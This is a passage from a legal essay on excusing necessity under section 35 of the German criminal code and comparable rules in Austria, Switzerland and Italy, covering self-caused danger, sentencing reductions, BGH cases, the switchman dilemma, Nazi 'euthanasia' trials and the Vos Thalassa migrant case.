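Leite objects that several existing theories treat the excuse as a concession by the community. He suspects that they use the individual as a means to the community's ends, and after surveying the literature he considers this confirmed. This is a worry in the sailor's case, since telling him that he is going to prison because his conviction is useful to others would be a poor answer to his question about the passenger.

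### Rights that a person has from birth

Leite's own theory begins with the list of interests in section 35. He describes life, limb and freedom of movement as existential and irreplaceable, and prefers to call them innate rights, which a person has from the start, whereas property has to be acquired. He quotes as an epigraph Thomas Hobbes's claim in *Leviathan* that nobody can give up the right to save himself from "Death, Wounds, and Imprisonment", which is nearly the list in section 35.

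Leite also describes punishment as a "withdrawal" of innate rights, since a prison sentence takes away a person's liberty. A theory of culpability must then explain when the state may withdraw these rights. Leite links the principle of culpability to a person's plan for their life. He calls this a revision of the concept of culpability because he thinks the prevailing concept has the wrong starting point.

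These premises suggest an argument for the excuse. People can normally keep their innate rights by obeying the criminal law. In an emergency they cannot. The ferry passenger, for example, loses her life if she obeys and her liberty if she does not. If the state punished her, it would be taking away one innate right because she refused to surrender another. The argument applies equally to people who act calmly, because their lives are in just as much danger, so it avoids the difficulty that the majority view has with them.

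Leite treats self-causation as one of the cases in which a person can reasonably be expected to accept the danger, separate from special legal relationships and proportionality. His premises allow a simple defence of denying the excuse to someone who caused the danger. The sailor could have kept both his life and his liberty by packing a life jacket, a choice the passenger never had. The state can therefore tell the sailor that it gave him a fair chance to avoid punishment, which it could not truthfully tell the passenger.

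But innate rights do not seem like something a person can lose through carelessness. Hobbes's line contains no exception for people who got themselves into danger, and the sailor's life is worth as much after his mistake as before it. A defender of the exclusion can answer that the sailor keeps his right to life and loses only his claim to go unpunished if he saves himself by harming someone else. The strength of that answer depends on how easily he could have avoided the danger. Packing a life jacket is easy, but avoiding a danger that builds up over years may be very hard.

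The idea of an earlier chance seems the best answer to the puzzle, and supporters of the other two theories can use it too. It holds even if the sailor was as afraid as the passenger, because it concerns what he could have done before he was afraid. It also rules out the reading that causing the danger is enough by itself, since the careful driver who ended up in a canal had no comparable chance to avoid the danger. But it does not explain why the sailor should be convicted of an intentional killing, the same label given to someone who killed for money. The code deals with part of that problem at sentencing.

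### The sentence after the excuse is lost

Under section 35(1), a court that refuses the excuse because the person caused the danger "may" reduce the penalty under section 49(1). That section contains the code's general scheme for reducing penalties:

- A life sentence becomes a sentence of at least three years.
- The maximum of any fixed term falls to three quarters.
- A minimum of ten or five years falls to two years, a minimum of three or two years to six months, and a minimum of one year to three months.

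Section 212 sets a minimum of five years for intentional killing, and life in especially serious cases (lexmea, *§ 212 StGB*). The longest fixed term in German law is fifteen years. Murder, under section 211, carries a life sentence and requires an additional feature, such as treachery. A killer acts treacherously by exploiting a victim who suspects nothing and is therefore defenceless, as the wife did when she shot her husband in his sleep. A sailor who tears off his companion's life jacket in an open struggle would normally fall under section 212. If he waited until she had fallen asleep on the upturned hull, it could be murder.

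| Offence | Ordinary penalty | After one reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional killing, section 212(1) | 5 to 15 years | 2 years to 11 years 3 months |
| Especially serious case, section 212(2) | Life | 3 to 15 years |
| Murder, section 211 | Life | 3 to 15 years |

The reduction matters most at the lower end of the sentencing range. German courts can suspend a prison sentence of up to two years if there are special circumstances. The reduced minimum for intentional killing short of murder is two years, so a sailor who has lost the excuse could, in the mildest case, avoid prison altogether. The reduced minimum for murder is three years, which is too long to suspend.

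A court can also classify an intentional killing as a less serious case under section 213, which carries one to ten years in prison. But if it relies on the emergency to do so, section 50 prevents it from using the same emergency again to reduce the sentence under section 49(1).

Because the reduction is optional, the court can match the sentence to the seriousness of the earlier fault. A sailor who forgot his life jacket in a hurry has a much stronger claim to a reduction than the skipper who deliberately brought one too few. The skipper may well face the unreduced range of five to fifteen years.

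A firefighter who had to accept the danger because of her special legal relationship always faces the full sentencing range. Suppose she pushes a resident off a ladder to escape a fire, and the resident dies. The court cannot use her fear as a reason to sentence her to less than five years. She is treated more harshly than the sailor, even though he created his own emergency and she did not. Roxin's theory can explain this by society's need to rely on her. The majority view has to hold that breaching her duty adds so much wrong that it cancels whatever reduction in blame her fear would otherwise bring.

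A proposal that is not yet law may soon move the line between murder and other intentional killings. In November 2026 the justice minister announced plans to add "gender-specific motives" to the murder section (Rath 2026, *Tötung von Frauen*). *Femizid als Mordmerkmal* (Schebitz 2026) reports that the ministry's draft deals with the existing category of base motives and with vocabulary left over from the Nazi period.

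### Mistakes about the emergency

Section 35(2) requires a reduction on the same section 49(1) scale for an avoidable mistake about the facts. Suppose a woman smells smoke in a theatre, believes that fire is about to cut off the only exit, and throws a man down the stairs to get past him. The smoke came from a machine on the stage. She goes unpunished unless she could have known this, in which case she receives the reduced punishment.

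The rule is more generous than the one for people who do not realise they are breaking the law. Under section 17, if that mistake was avoidable, the penalty only "may be mitigated", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation. The woman in the theatre is also better placed than the sailor, who was in real danger but can only hope for a reduction. There is some logic in this, because she would have had a complete excuse if she had been right about the fire, while he does not have one even on the true facts.

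People can also be mistaken about their own part in the danger. A man may believe that his boat is sinking because it hit a log, when his own botched repair has given way. The wording of section 35(2) seems to cover him, since he would have an excuse if he were right. It does not help a man who knows that his repair has failed but thinks this makes no legal difference, because he is mistaken about the law rather than the facts.

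In the case of the wife who shot her violent husband, the regional court had avoided a life sentence by relying on an earlier BGH decision, which allows a lower sentencing range for treacherous murders in exceptional circumstances. An avoidable mistake would have led to the same range, three to fifteen years. The BGH nevertheless told the new trial court to consider the mistake first, and expected the result to be better for her.

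The reason is that courts give a mitigating fact little further weight once it has opened a lower sentencing range. The regional court opened the lower range because the years of abuse made the case exceptional, so the abuse could not count for much when the court chose a sentence within that range. If the mistake had opened the range instead, the abuse would still have carried its full weight, and the wife's nine-year sentence might have been considerably shorter.

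Whether she could have avoided her mistake depended partly on whether she could think calmly and on what kept her from seeing her real situation. The BGH thought it rather unlikely that her physical and mental state had prevented her from judging her options realistically. This view demanded a lot of her, given that she had tried to kill herself three times.

### The man who knelt on his friend

Twenty years later the BGH applied the duty to look for alternatives to someone who had far less time. The defendant in BGH (2023), case 5 StR 80/23, lived with several other men in workers' accommodation in Hamburg and shared a room with a friend. One night in August 2021 two of the flatmates beat the friend badly. The next afternoon one of them attacked the friend again in the kitchen and ordered him to wipe up his own blood. The attacker told the defendant to kneel on the friend for a photograph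 or get the same beating. He had hurt the defendant before, and the defendant obeyed.

He knew that the attacker would treat this humiliation as a reason to go on. Soon afterwards the same two flatmates beat the friend in the bathroom with a bicycle chain, a shower hose and a metal towel rail, and left him unresponsive on a mattress. The defendant had gone out to buy alcohol. When he came back, he saw the blood and understood that his friend needed help, but he did nothing. Someone from a neighbouring building called the emergency services, who arrived shortly after eleven that night. Without prompt treatment the friend would very probably have died.

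The regional court excused the kneeling under section 35 and acquitted the defendant of aiding an attempted murder. It convicted him of failure to render assistance, an offence that anyone can commit by ignoring an emergency, and sentenced him to ten months for leaving his friend without help. The prosecution appealed, and the BGH set aside both parts of the judgment and ordered a new trial.

The BGH objected that the regional court, in assessing the kneeling, had considered only whether the defendant could have run away or kept out of reach. The court should also have asked whether he had thought of appealing to the two other flatmates in the kitchen or threatening to fetch the police. If a reasonable observer would see several acceptable ways to respond to a danger, a person can claim the excuse only if they have examined those options to the best of their ability. This duty becomes stricter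 as the act becomes more serious. The defendant had particular reason to look for another way because he knew that his friend would suffer further violence.

In the wife's case, the BGH discussed the duty to examine alternatives when deciding whether a mistake was avoidable. In the Hamburg case, it made the duty a condition of the excuse itself, so someone who never thinks about the alternatives can lose the excuse even if none of them would have worked. The BGH acknowledged that two commentaries criticise how far it takes the duty.

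The alternatives in the kitchen were not very promising either. The defendant might have asked the two flatmates for help, but one of them had taken part in the beating the night before. Threatening to call the police might have provoked the attack he feared. The BGH did not find that either option would have succeeded, and left the facts to the new trial. But it still expected the defendant to consider them, which would have been hard for a frightened man to do at the time.

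### A duty to rescue after an excused wrong

The second half of the judgment would apply even if the defendant had a complete excuse for the kneeling. German law normally punishes people for harm they cause by acting, but under section 13 it also punishes those who fail to prevent harm they were legally responsible for preventing. A person's own dangerous conduct can create this responsibility, a ground known as *Ingerenz*. Hefendehl (2023) reports in *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt* that most scholars and the courts accept this ground, although a minority, including Lampe and Schünemann, does not.

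The duty arises only if the earlier conduct created or helped to create a danger. For a duty to prevent a death, death must have been a near danger. Ordinary conduct that society approves of does not normally count, so the conduct must have been objectively contrary to duty, but it need not have been culpable. The BGH held that an act excused under section 35 can also give rise to the duty, because the act remains unlawful. By joining in the abuse, the defendant may have encouraged the attacker to go further, so he may have been bound to save his friend's life.

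The exclusion and the duty to rescue concern different dangers. A person loses the excuse by causing the danger they want to escape, but acquires a duty to rescue by contributing to the danger someone else is in. The defendant had not caused the threat against himself, so the exclusion did not prevent him from being excused, but he had still made his friend's position worse.

The shipwreck case that opens the German textbooks shows how the two rules apply together. A castaway who pushes another man off a plank to save himself has an excuse for the push. If a lifeboat then picks him up while the other man is still struggling in the water, he is no longer in danger and no longer excused. Because the push was unlawful, he must do what he can to rescue the man. If he does nothing, he may be guilty of killing by omission.

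The difference could be large for the defendant in Hamburg. Failure to render assistance carries at most a year in prison. The BGH thought he might instead have committed an attempted killing by omission, if he realised his friend could die and accepted it. Sentencing would then start from the range for intentional killing. Section 13 and the rules on attempt each allow a reduction, and if the court granted both, the range would run from six months to about eight years and five months. The regional court had found that he could have helped without endangering himself, so on those findings he could not claim a second excuse for the hours in which he did nothing.

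German scholars dispute whether a threat justifies an act or only excuses it, and much also depends on the answer. If the kneeling had been lawful under section 34, it would not have breached a duty, and on the BGH's reasoning it could not have made the defendant responsible for his friend's life. The BGH notes that the commentator Weigend would go further in cases of justifying necessity. The court considered the kneeling only under section 35, which left the friend with the stronger claim to be rescued.

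A month later the BGH applied the duty to a man who had joined in a group's wrongdoing without being threatened. The judgment of September 2023, which Omnilex (2023) reproduces, concerned a social worker at a facility where staff unlawfully locked residents in a "problem room". He had gone along with the practice because it made his working day easier, and had ordered a confinement himself at least once. The BGH held that this had encouraged his colleagues and increased the danger to the residents' liberty. He therefore had a duty to prevent later confinements, including those that others ordered.

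## Danger to relatives and to strangers

A father takes his small daughter and a colleague sailing and carelessly leaves two of the three life jackets ashore. The colleague is wearing the third. When the boat capsizes, the father, who can swim, tears the jacket off the colleague and puts it on his daughter, who cannot. The colleague drowns.

If he had taken the life jacket for himself, he would probably lose the excuse, like the sailor in the textbooks, but he took it for a child who had no part in packing the boat.

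### When the rescuer caused the danger

The wording of section 35 counts against the father. He caused the danger and committed the offence, and the clause on self-caused danger makes no exception for a danger to someone else.

Hefendehl nevertheless thinks the father keeps the excuse, and reports that this is the prevailing view. One reason is that he is under even more pressure than other rescuers, because he also wants to put right his own mistake. The other is that the daughter should not have to suffer for what her father did wrong.

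The argument from pressure isn't enough on its own. The careless sailor loses his excuse despite extreme pressure, and it is not obvious why greater pressure from the same source should help the father.

Hefendehl qualifies the argument about the daughter by pointing out that rescuers act because they want to help, not because they expect to be excused. The father would therefore take the life jacket whatever the code provided. By the time a court decided whether to punish him, his daughter would be safe, and the colleague, who had also done nothing wrong, would be dead.

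A better argument starts from the phrase "accept the danger". A sailor who accepts the danger suffers for his own carelessness, but if the father accepts it, his daughter suffers for his. One can believe that people should bear the results of their own mistakes, even death, without believing that they should let their children die of them. Self-caused danger is only a standard example of when someone can be expected to accept a danger, so a court can find that the father caused the danger and still decide that it could not expect him to watch his daughter drown. Portugal's code has an express exception for protecting another person, though in its rule on justification rather than excuse.

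This argument is much weaker if the father left the life jackets behind on purpose, planning to take the colleague's if anything went wrong. He would then have decided in the harbour that she should bear the risk.

### When the relative caused the danger

The case of the cannabis grower who gave in to a threat to shoot his brother-in-law in the knee raises the opposite problem. If the police could not have helped, and the brother-in-law had carelessly borrowed from people he knew to be violent, the grower himself would have done nothing to cause the danger.

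Müssig, in a commentary that Hefendehl cites, argues against excusing the rescuer in such a case. He reasons that the interests of a person who brought an emergency on himself deserve less protection, even when somebody else comes to his rescue. This argument has some force. If the brother-in-law beat up a stranger to save his own knee, he might well lose the excuse. It seems odd to excuse a rescuer for the same attack merely because he is related to the man who borrowed the money.

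Hefendehl replies that the code requires the offender to have caused the danger "himself" (*selbst*), and the grower did not. Hefendehl also argues that people do not usually love a brother less because he was foolish about money, so the pressure on a rescuer is the same whether or not the relative was to blame.

The reply based on the wording is weaker than it looks, because Müssig could rely on the general test of reasonable expectation instead. The reply based on pressure is stronger, because section 35 is about whether the rescuer deserves blame. The weighing of interests under section 34 determines how much protection the brother-in-law's interests deserve.

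The odd result is also less troubling than it seems, because under German law an excuse benefits only the person who has it. If the brother-in-law talked the grower into beating up the stranger, a court could still convict the brother-in-law of incitement, because the beating remains unlawful and he has no excuse of his own.

### The switchman and the unwritten excuse

Section 35 does not apply when the people in danger are strangers. It therefore cannot excuse someone whose only claim is that they are protecting the public, as some AI developers say they are. This limit is hardest to accept when many lives are at stake.

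Hans Welzel, a German scholar of criminal law, published the standard example in 1951. A freight train is heading for a crowded passenger train standing on the same track. A switchman sees this and diverts the freight train onto a siding, where it kills a group of track workers. He has no justification, however many passengers he saves, and no excuse under section 35, because the passengers are strangers to him. Under the text of the code, he is guilty of intentional killing.

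Many scholars would acquit him under supra-statutory excusing necessity (*übergesetzlicher entschuldigender Notstand*), an excuse not found in the code. *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 2)* (Hefendehl 2023) sets two conditions: the person must have been under pressure comparable to that in section 35, and must have averted a greater harm. As under section 35, the act remains wrongful.

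Scholars dispute whether judges may create such an excuse. Hefendehl holds that the excuses in the code are not exhaustive and that courts and scholars are free to develop others. But he also says that this one mainly widens the circle of people whom section 35 protects. The legislature drew that circle narrowly, and a critic can object that judges should not widen it. The usual reason for the limit is that danger to a stranger puts less pressure on a rescuer than danger to the rescuer's own child. Hefendehl answers that the state may have no need to punish even where the rescuer has no personal tie to the person in danger. No German court has yet explicitly recognised the excuse.

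Its supporters also disagree about whom it covers. Roxin and Greco, whose textbook Hefendehl cites, would not excuse the switchman. The track workers were safe until he moved the points, and Roxin and Greco think people would lose trust in the law if someone could redirect a deadly danger at bystanders and go unpunished.

They judge a pilot who shoots down a hijacked airliner differently. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a plane if terrorists were about to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006 because it violated the human dignity and right to life of the innocent passengers. The court did not decide whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime. According to Hefendehl, the prevailing view is that the pilot could be excused, because the passengers would have died in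 any case.

The answer then depends on whether the passengers would have died anyway. They might overpower the hijackers and land the plane, and a pilot watching from outside can hardly rule this out. The law also protects a person's life even when they have only minutes to live.

In Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, such a pilot stands trial and the audience votes on the verdict. When German television broadcast a film of it in 2016, 87 percent of the viewers who voted chose acquittal, compared with just under 60 percent in German theatres. These votes are some evidence that an acquittal would not shock the public, but viewers could choose only between acquittal and life imprisonment for murder. Thomas Fischer, a federal judge, called the broadcast a manipulation of the public.

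The excuse also depends on how many lives the act saves and how many it takes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, German lawyers discussed a doctor who takes a ventilator away from one patient to save another with better prospects. Most refuse to excuse the doctor, because the act usually saves only one life by sacrificing another.

### The doctors who said they had stayed to save patients

The courts first faced the problem in trials over the Nazi programme to murder psychiatric patients and disabled people, which the regime called "euthanasia". An office in Berlin sent registration forms to hospitals and used the answers to select victims. Buses took the victims to transit centres and then to killing centres such as Hadamar in Hesse, where staff gassed them. After the war, some of the doctors who had helped with the selections said they had stayed in their posts to save as many patients as they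 could.

Bryant's study of the trials, *Confronting the "Good Death"* (2005), traces how courts came to accept this defence. In early 1947 a Frankfurt court rejected it in the case of Mathilde Weber, who ran a children's ward at the Kalmenhof institution. Weber said she had stayed to protect the children, but the death records made this hard to believe. Before the ward opened, one or two children a month had died at Kalmenhof. Afterwards the average was fifty-five. When Weber and the nurse who gave the fatal doses were both on leave for six weeks in 1943, no child in the ward died. Six died within four days of their return. The court convicted Weber of murder, although after an appeal it treated her as an accomplice.

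The first acquittal came in 1948, in Koblenz. Karl Todt, the director of the Scheuern institution, and Adolf Thiel, its physician, had helped to send about 1,000 patients to their deaths. The court accepted that they had saved 250 others by discharging them, exaggerating their ability to work or hiding them from visiting selectors. It believed that if the two men had resigned, Berlin would have replaced them with obedient Nazis and more patients would have died. Their conduct was unlawful, but the court excused it because of a "collision of duties" between the duty not to take part in a crime and the duty to save patients.

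Later the same year, a court in Düsseldorf went further and held that Walter Creutz had been justified. Creutz had overseen the psychiatric hospitals of the Rhine province and had passed on the transport lists. The court found that he had organised a plan of sabotage, and that only 946 of about 5,000 patients marked for death had reached the killing centres. It compared him to a man who sees three climbers hanging from one rope and cuts it to save at least one.

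If Creutz was justified in forwarding a list, he acted lawfully, and the patients on it had no right to defend themselves against that act. That implication is alarming, and the Koblenz court's solution at least left the victims that right.

In 1949 the Supreme Court for the British Zone reviewed a Münster court's acquittal of three doctors who had taken part in killing about 1,000 people, and it rejected the Düsseldorf court's reasoning. *Der Prozeß der weiteren Rehabilitierung und offenen Wiedereingliederung der Kriegsverbrecher* (1955), an article in an East German law journal, describes the decision with open hostility. The Supreme Court held that lives are of equal value and that nobody may weigh them against each other. But it was prepared to leave the doctors unpunished on a "personal" ground if they had disapproved of the killings and taken part only to prevent, disrupt and limit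 them. Such a ground removes the penalty but not the guilt, which is close to what Kant proposed for the man on the plank. The trial court still had to establish whether the doctors met these conditions.

The BGH, which began work in 1950, never granted this exemption. Its main decision on the subject, published in 1953, concerned a Dr P., who had checked transfer lists from May 1941. According to Hefendehl, the guidelines allowed him to remove about 5 percent of the names, but he removed 25 to 30 percent. He saved thirty or forty young people by falsely describing them as educable, and had 200 patients brought back from institutions in Hesse.

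The BGH held that he had still knowingly aided murder. He knew what the lists were for, and he had helped send particular patients to their deaths by deciding against them. His wish to prevent as many killings as possible did not change his intention towards those patients, and his private reservation about the programme was irrelevant.

That made him an accomplice, but an accomplice can have an excuse. Kristian Kühl, whose textbook Hefendehl quotes, thinks the doctors in this case met all the conditions of the unwritten excuse. Hefendehl adds that there is no need to punish someone for resisting a criminal regime as far as they can, since many people would see such resistance as a moral duty.

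Lower courts continued to acquit. In December 1953 a Cologne court tried Alfred Leu for the murder of hundreds of adults and seventy children. Some witnesses said they had seen killings by lethal injection on Leu's wards, and others said he had openly supported killing the mentally ill. The court acquitted him, accepting that he had taken part only to oppose the programme from within. Bryant regards Leu as a proven killer and attributes such verdicts largely to West Germans' political desire to put Nazi crimes behind them and recover their sovereignty. West German courts convicted 809 people of Nazi crimes in 1950 and only 21 in 1955. The acquittals are therefore weak authority for the excuse, even where the legal reasoning is careful.

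### "I took part to prevent worse"

Many of the dilemmas that doctors described after the war turned out to be lies. The exact share would be hard to establish because the courts often had little evidence besides testimony. Bryant notes that in Creutz's case there were few documents, and some of the main witnesses were defendants.

Even an honest doctor needed more than good intentions. The defence has at least four premises:

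1. The killings would have continued without the doctor, and a successor would have saved fewer people.
2. The doctor could save patients only by taking part.
3. The doctor took part for that reason and used the position to save people.
4. The patients whom the doctor gave up would have died anyway.

The courts in Koblenz and Düsseldorf almost took it for granted that a zealous successor would have replaced a defendant who stepped down. The Düsseldorf court's best evidence came from Vienna, where the official in charge of the health system had resigned in protest and Berlin had appointed a committed Nazi. Half of Vienna's psychiatric patients died, compared with 7.5 percent in the Rhine province. This supports Creutz, but it is only one comparison, and the two places may have differed in other ways. The evidence from Kalmenhof is mixed. No child died under the doctor who stood in for Weber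 in 1943, perhaps because the nurse was also away. But the permanent successor, in 1944, was Hermann Wesse, who had already killed children at another hospital.

Taking part was not always the only option. Creutz learned from a pastor that the institutions of the Inner Mission, a Protestant welfare organisation, had refused to fill in the forms. A doctor who could also have refused, or who could have discharged patients without approving any transports, did not need to hand over any patients. The strength of this objection depends on what refusal would have achieved at a particular hospital, since officials in Berlin could send their own selectors, as they did to the Andernach hospital in March 1941.

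The doctor's purpose is easier to test. Someone who strikes off five times as many names as the rules allow is probably trying to save people. The numbers at Scheuern are more ambiguous, since a doctor who willingly cooperated might also have kept some patients back, for instance as useful workers. Giving lethal injections is even harder to explain as part of a rescue.

The claim that the victims would have died anyway is the least secure. The Düsseldorf court's three climbers hang from the same rope and cannot all be saved. The patients were in a different position, because if a doctor could take a quarter of the names off a list, hardly anyone on it was certain to die until the doctor had decided whom to leave there. Perhaps some patients had to die because Berlin would have noticed if the doctor had struck off more names, but nothing determined which patients. Kühl does not think this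 selection rules out the excuse, since it is enough that giving up some patients was necessary to save the others. On that view the doctors resemble the pilot more than the switchman, because all the patients on the lists were already in danger. The resemblance is closest for doctors who only removed names. A doctor who added a patient to replace one who had been struck off would, like the switchman, have endangered someone who was not already in danger.

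### Prior fault and the unwritten excuse

Writers on the unwritten excuse have paid little attention to the case where the switchman himself put the freight train on the wrong track by setting the points carelessly. Hefendehl says that the excuse's remaining conditions follow those of section 35, which suggests that the exclusion for self-caused danger should apply as well. The Koblenz court also seems to have thought it relevant how the conflict arose. In Bryant's summary, it found Todt and Thiel in a quandary "not of their own making".

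German law treats prior fault differently for different excuses. Section 33 excuses people who exceed the limits of self-defence out of confusion, fear or fright. The BGH once refused this excuse to a man whose defence it regarded as an abuse of the right from the outset, and lawyers read the decision as covering anyone who had provoked the attack by grossly improper conduct. The court later abandoned that broad rule and now allows the excuse as long as the person still had some right of self-defence. Hefendehl agrees, because section 33, unlike section 35, contains no exclusion for people at fault, and the constitution forbids courts to add one at the defendant's expense. This objection does not apply to limits on the unwritten excuse, because that excuse has no statutory text, and judges who may create an excuse may also deny it to people who caused the danger.

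The argument in favor of the father in the boat also applies to the careless switchman, since the passengers would suffer for his mistake if he did nothing. But the father was saving his own child, and the law already makes an exception for that. The switchman harmed workers who were safe until he acted, and he is asking for an exception that the legislature did not provide. It seems reasonable to be stricter with him than with the father about fault in causing the danger.

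For the doctors, much depends on when they understood what they were doing. In the summer of 1940, Todt filled in forms on 500 to 600 patients without knowing what Berlin wanted them for. He and Thiel realised the purpose only when death notices arrived after the first transports, in March 1941. On the breach-of-duty reading, completing the 1940 forms would count as prior fault only if Todt should have foreseen their use. Completing forms after March 1941 was part of the crime itself, for which the two men needed an excuse.

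A doctor who took up such a post knowing about the killings would have entered the conflict deliberately, but wanting to rescue patients would be an adequate reason for doing so. A doctor who joined because they believed in the programme, and began to save patients only after having second thoughts, would have a much weaker case. That doctor could foresee from the start that people would die, and could have stayed out. If a court refused the excuse on this ground, it could still reduce the sentence to reflect the rescues, as section 35 allows for people who caused their own danger.

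## The rules in Austria, Switzerland, Italy, Spain, Portugal and France

Under section 35 of the German code, people who "caused" the danger can lose the excuse, and German courts and scholars have had to work out how much fault this requires. The codes of Austria, Italy, Spain and Portugal use more specific wording. Switzerland dropped its fault condition at the end of 2006. The French code has never had one, but French judges apply one.

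All six countries cover more rescuers than Germany does, because the defence in each extends to a danger facing any other person, with no requirement of kinship or friendship. A switchman who diverts a freight train to save strangers can therefore invoke the text of the code, where in Germany he would need an unwritten excuse, although his defence may still fail for other reasons.

### Austria

Section 10 of the Austrian code has the same title as section 35 of the German code, *entschuldigender Notstand*, and likewise leaves the act unlawful but the person not culpable. The excuse has three conditions, according to the text in JUSLINE's *§ 10 StGB Entschuldigender Notstand*, an entry in an Austrian legal database. The person must act to avert an imminent and significant harm to themselves or someone else. The damage their act threatens must not be disproportionately greater than that harm.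 Finally, a person attached to the values the law protects could not have been expected to act differently in the same position.

The excuse covers a wide range of interests. According to a note that JUSLINE (1970) attaches to an older Supreme Court ruling, the drafters of the present code did not want to limit the excuse to interests that a person may protect in self-defence. They cared only whether the emergency could have moved a law-abiding person to act. The court does require a threat to the interests of individuals, so a danger to the public in the abstract is not enough (headnote in JUSLINE, *RS OGH 1995/5/30*, 1995).

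Under section 10(2), people lose the excuse if they "knowingly" (*bewußt*) exposed themselves to the danger without a reason that the legal order recognises. This was a deliberate move away from the older negligence standard. Under the older law, according to JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1967/3/14* (1967), the emergency had to threaten life, liberty or property, and the person must not have been at fault for it. The Supreme Court explained fault in the same year in the case of Robert Jan Verbelen, a Belgian SS officer tried in Vienna. According to the headnote printed by JUSLINE (1967), a person was at fault if they could have foreseen, with proper care, the need to interfere with other people's interests. This is very close to the foresight that Hefendehl requires in Germany today.

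The present Austrian code took effect on 1 January 1975, the same day as the German reform, but the two legislatures moved in opposite directions. The Germans replaced a word for fault with a word for causation, while the Austrians raised the threshold for losing the excuse from carelessness to knowledge. A sailor who forgets his life jacket therefore keeps the excuse in Austria, while one who notices that it is missing and sails anyway probably loses it. Austrian lawyers do not always follow the new wording. Harlander & Partner's *Exculpatory Necessity*, a law firm's guide for clients, excludes any danger that the person brought about "intentionally or negligently", which was the rule before 1975.

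The requirement of a recognised reason resembles the German reading on which a person must have had an adequate reason for entering the danger. But here the judge must ask whether the law recognises the reason, not how sensible the choice was. A rescuer in a burning house clearly has such a reason. A mountaineer's case is less clear. Climbing is lawful, but being legally free to do something may not count as a reason for doing it. If it does, the clause will apply to few people who were not already breaking the law.

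Several Supreme Court decisions concern such people. According to JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1977/11/4 13Os131/77* (1977), a prisoner who escapes has no excuse for offences committed to avert a danger that the escape exposed him to. JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1976/12/8* (1976) gives the example of a soldier who deserts to avoid arrest for an earlier offence and likewise has no excuse. In 1979 the court also denied the excuse to a courier who continued a drug transport out of fear of the people behind it.

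By 1986 the court had made this nearly a fixed rule. It held that anyone who voluntarily takes up a criminal activity must "in any case" be assumed to have entered the emergency without a recognised reason. The headnote, reproduced by JUSLINE, omits the word "knowingly" here. This omission matters because a person who agrees to carry one parcel of drugs has no lawful reason to do so but may know nothing about how the owners treat couriers who want to stop. Under the text of section 10(2), the prosecution should have to show that the courier knew of the danger as well as the crime.

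Austria has no half-excuse for people to whom the clause applies, but its sentencing rules treat circumstances that come close to an excuse as a mitigating factor, and a court can go below the ordinary minimum in exceptional cases. Austria is more lenient than Germany about careless mistakes. Someone who wrongly and negligently believes there is an emergency faces punishment only for a negligent offence, if the code contains one.

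### Switzerland

The Swiss rule is article 18, which droit-bilingue.ch's *Art. 18 Mitigatory act in a situation of necessity* prints in English and German. In the English version, a person with a complete defence "does not commit an offence", which suggests that the act was lawful, but in the German version the person does not act culpably (*nicht schuldhaft*). The German wording is the better guide, since article 17 already covers lawful acts that protect an interest of higher value.

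Article 18 protects life, limb and freedom, as well as "honour, property or other interests of high value". It has no clause on self-caused danger. The outcome depends on whether it was reasonable to expect the person to give up the endangered interest. If it was not, the person is not guilty. If it was, the court convicts but must impose a lower penalty, and the general rules on mitigation allow it to go below the statutory minimum.

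The earlier Swiss rule, article 34 of the code in force from 1942 to 2006, did have a fault condition, but only for people who acted to save their own interests. They went unpunished only if the danger was not their fault and nobody could reasonably expect them to give up the interest. If either condition failed, the judge had to reduce the penalty but was free to decide by how much. The article had no fault condition for someone who acted to save another person, so on the wording of the code alone, the careless father who took a colleague's life jacket for his daughter would have gone unpunished.

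Even without the clause, a Swiss court can decide that a sailor should bear a danger because he created it so carelessly, since his conduct affects what can reasonably be expected of him. But the code no longer requires that conclusion, and it doesn't specify how much carelessness is needed. This vagueness matters less than it would in Germany, because a Swiss sailor who loses the excuse is still entitled to a lower sentence, which a German court may refuse.

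The inclusion of property has a similar effect. Section 35 never excuses a business owner who commits an offence against a supplier to prevent immediate ruin. A Swiss court would probably expect the owner to lose the money, but it would then have to reduce the penalty if the danger was immediate and could not be averted otherwise. Those two conditions exclude most commercial trouble, which usually builds up slowly and leaves lawful alternatives, including bankruptcy.

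### Italy

Article 54 of the Italian code applies only when necessity forces someone to act to save themselves or others from a present danger of serious personal harm. The act must be proportionate to the danger, and the person must not have "voluntarily caused" the danger or had another way to avoid it. People with a particular legal duty to face danger cannot use the defence. The article also covers necessity created by another person's threat, and the person who made the threat is then liable for the offence.

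The code provides that such a person "is not punishable", which does not settle whether the act was lawful. Italian lawyers have traditionally classed article 54 among the justifications. But it can cover someone who saves one life by taking another, and many scholars find it hard to call that lawful. Some therefore treat the defence as an excuse, either in general or only when the interests are equal.

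"Voluntarily caused" sounds narrower than the German "caused", yet Italian courts have generally taken it to include negligence, so a driver who creates an emergency by speeding cannot plead necessity for what he then does to escape it. One argument for this reading is that the drafters did not use *dolo*, the technical word for intention in Italian criminal law. Another is that the speeding itself was voluntary. The second argument is weak, because the code refers to causing the danger voluntarily, and a driver can choose to speed without choosing the danger. Scholars who want to limit the clause to intention also object to stretching a word in a criminal code to the defendant's disadvantage.

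The reading matters because Italy has no partial defence for someone who fails on this point. He must rely mostly on the court's general power to mitigate, which can take up to a third off his sentence. The minimum for intentional killing is twenty-one years, so a sailor who lost the defence through carelessness could still face fourteen years if he had no other ground of mitigation. In Germany, his sentence could be as low as two years.

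### The *Vos Thalassa*

Italian courts decided their most revealing case on self-caused danger under the rule on self-defence. On 8 July 2018 the *Vos Thalassa*, an Italian-flagged tug that served a Libyan oil platform, picked up 67 migrants from a small wooden boat about to sink. The boat was in international waters, in the zone where Libya was responsible for rescues. The rescue centre in Rome informed the Libyan authorities, received no reply and directed the tug towards the Italian island of Lampedusa.

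At about ten that evening, the captain reported that the Libyan coast guard had ordered him to head south and hand the migrants over to a patrol boat about 15 miles off the African coast. He complied. When the migrants realised where the tug was going, some surrounded the sailor on watch and the first officer, repeated "No Libya" and threatened to throw themselves into the sea. They also made a throat-cutting gesture, which could have been a threat to the crew or a sign of what they feared in Libya. The captain turned the tug round and called for an Italian military ship. The *Diciotti*, a coast guard vessel, took the migrants to Trapani in Sicily.

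Prosecutors charged two men from Ghana and Sudan, as leaders of the protest, with threatening and resisting public officials and helping migrants enter Italy illegally. The case went through three courts.

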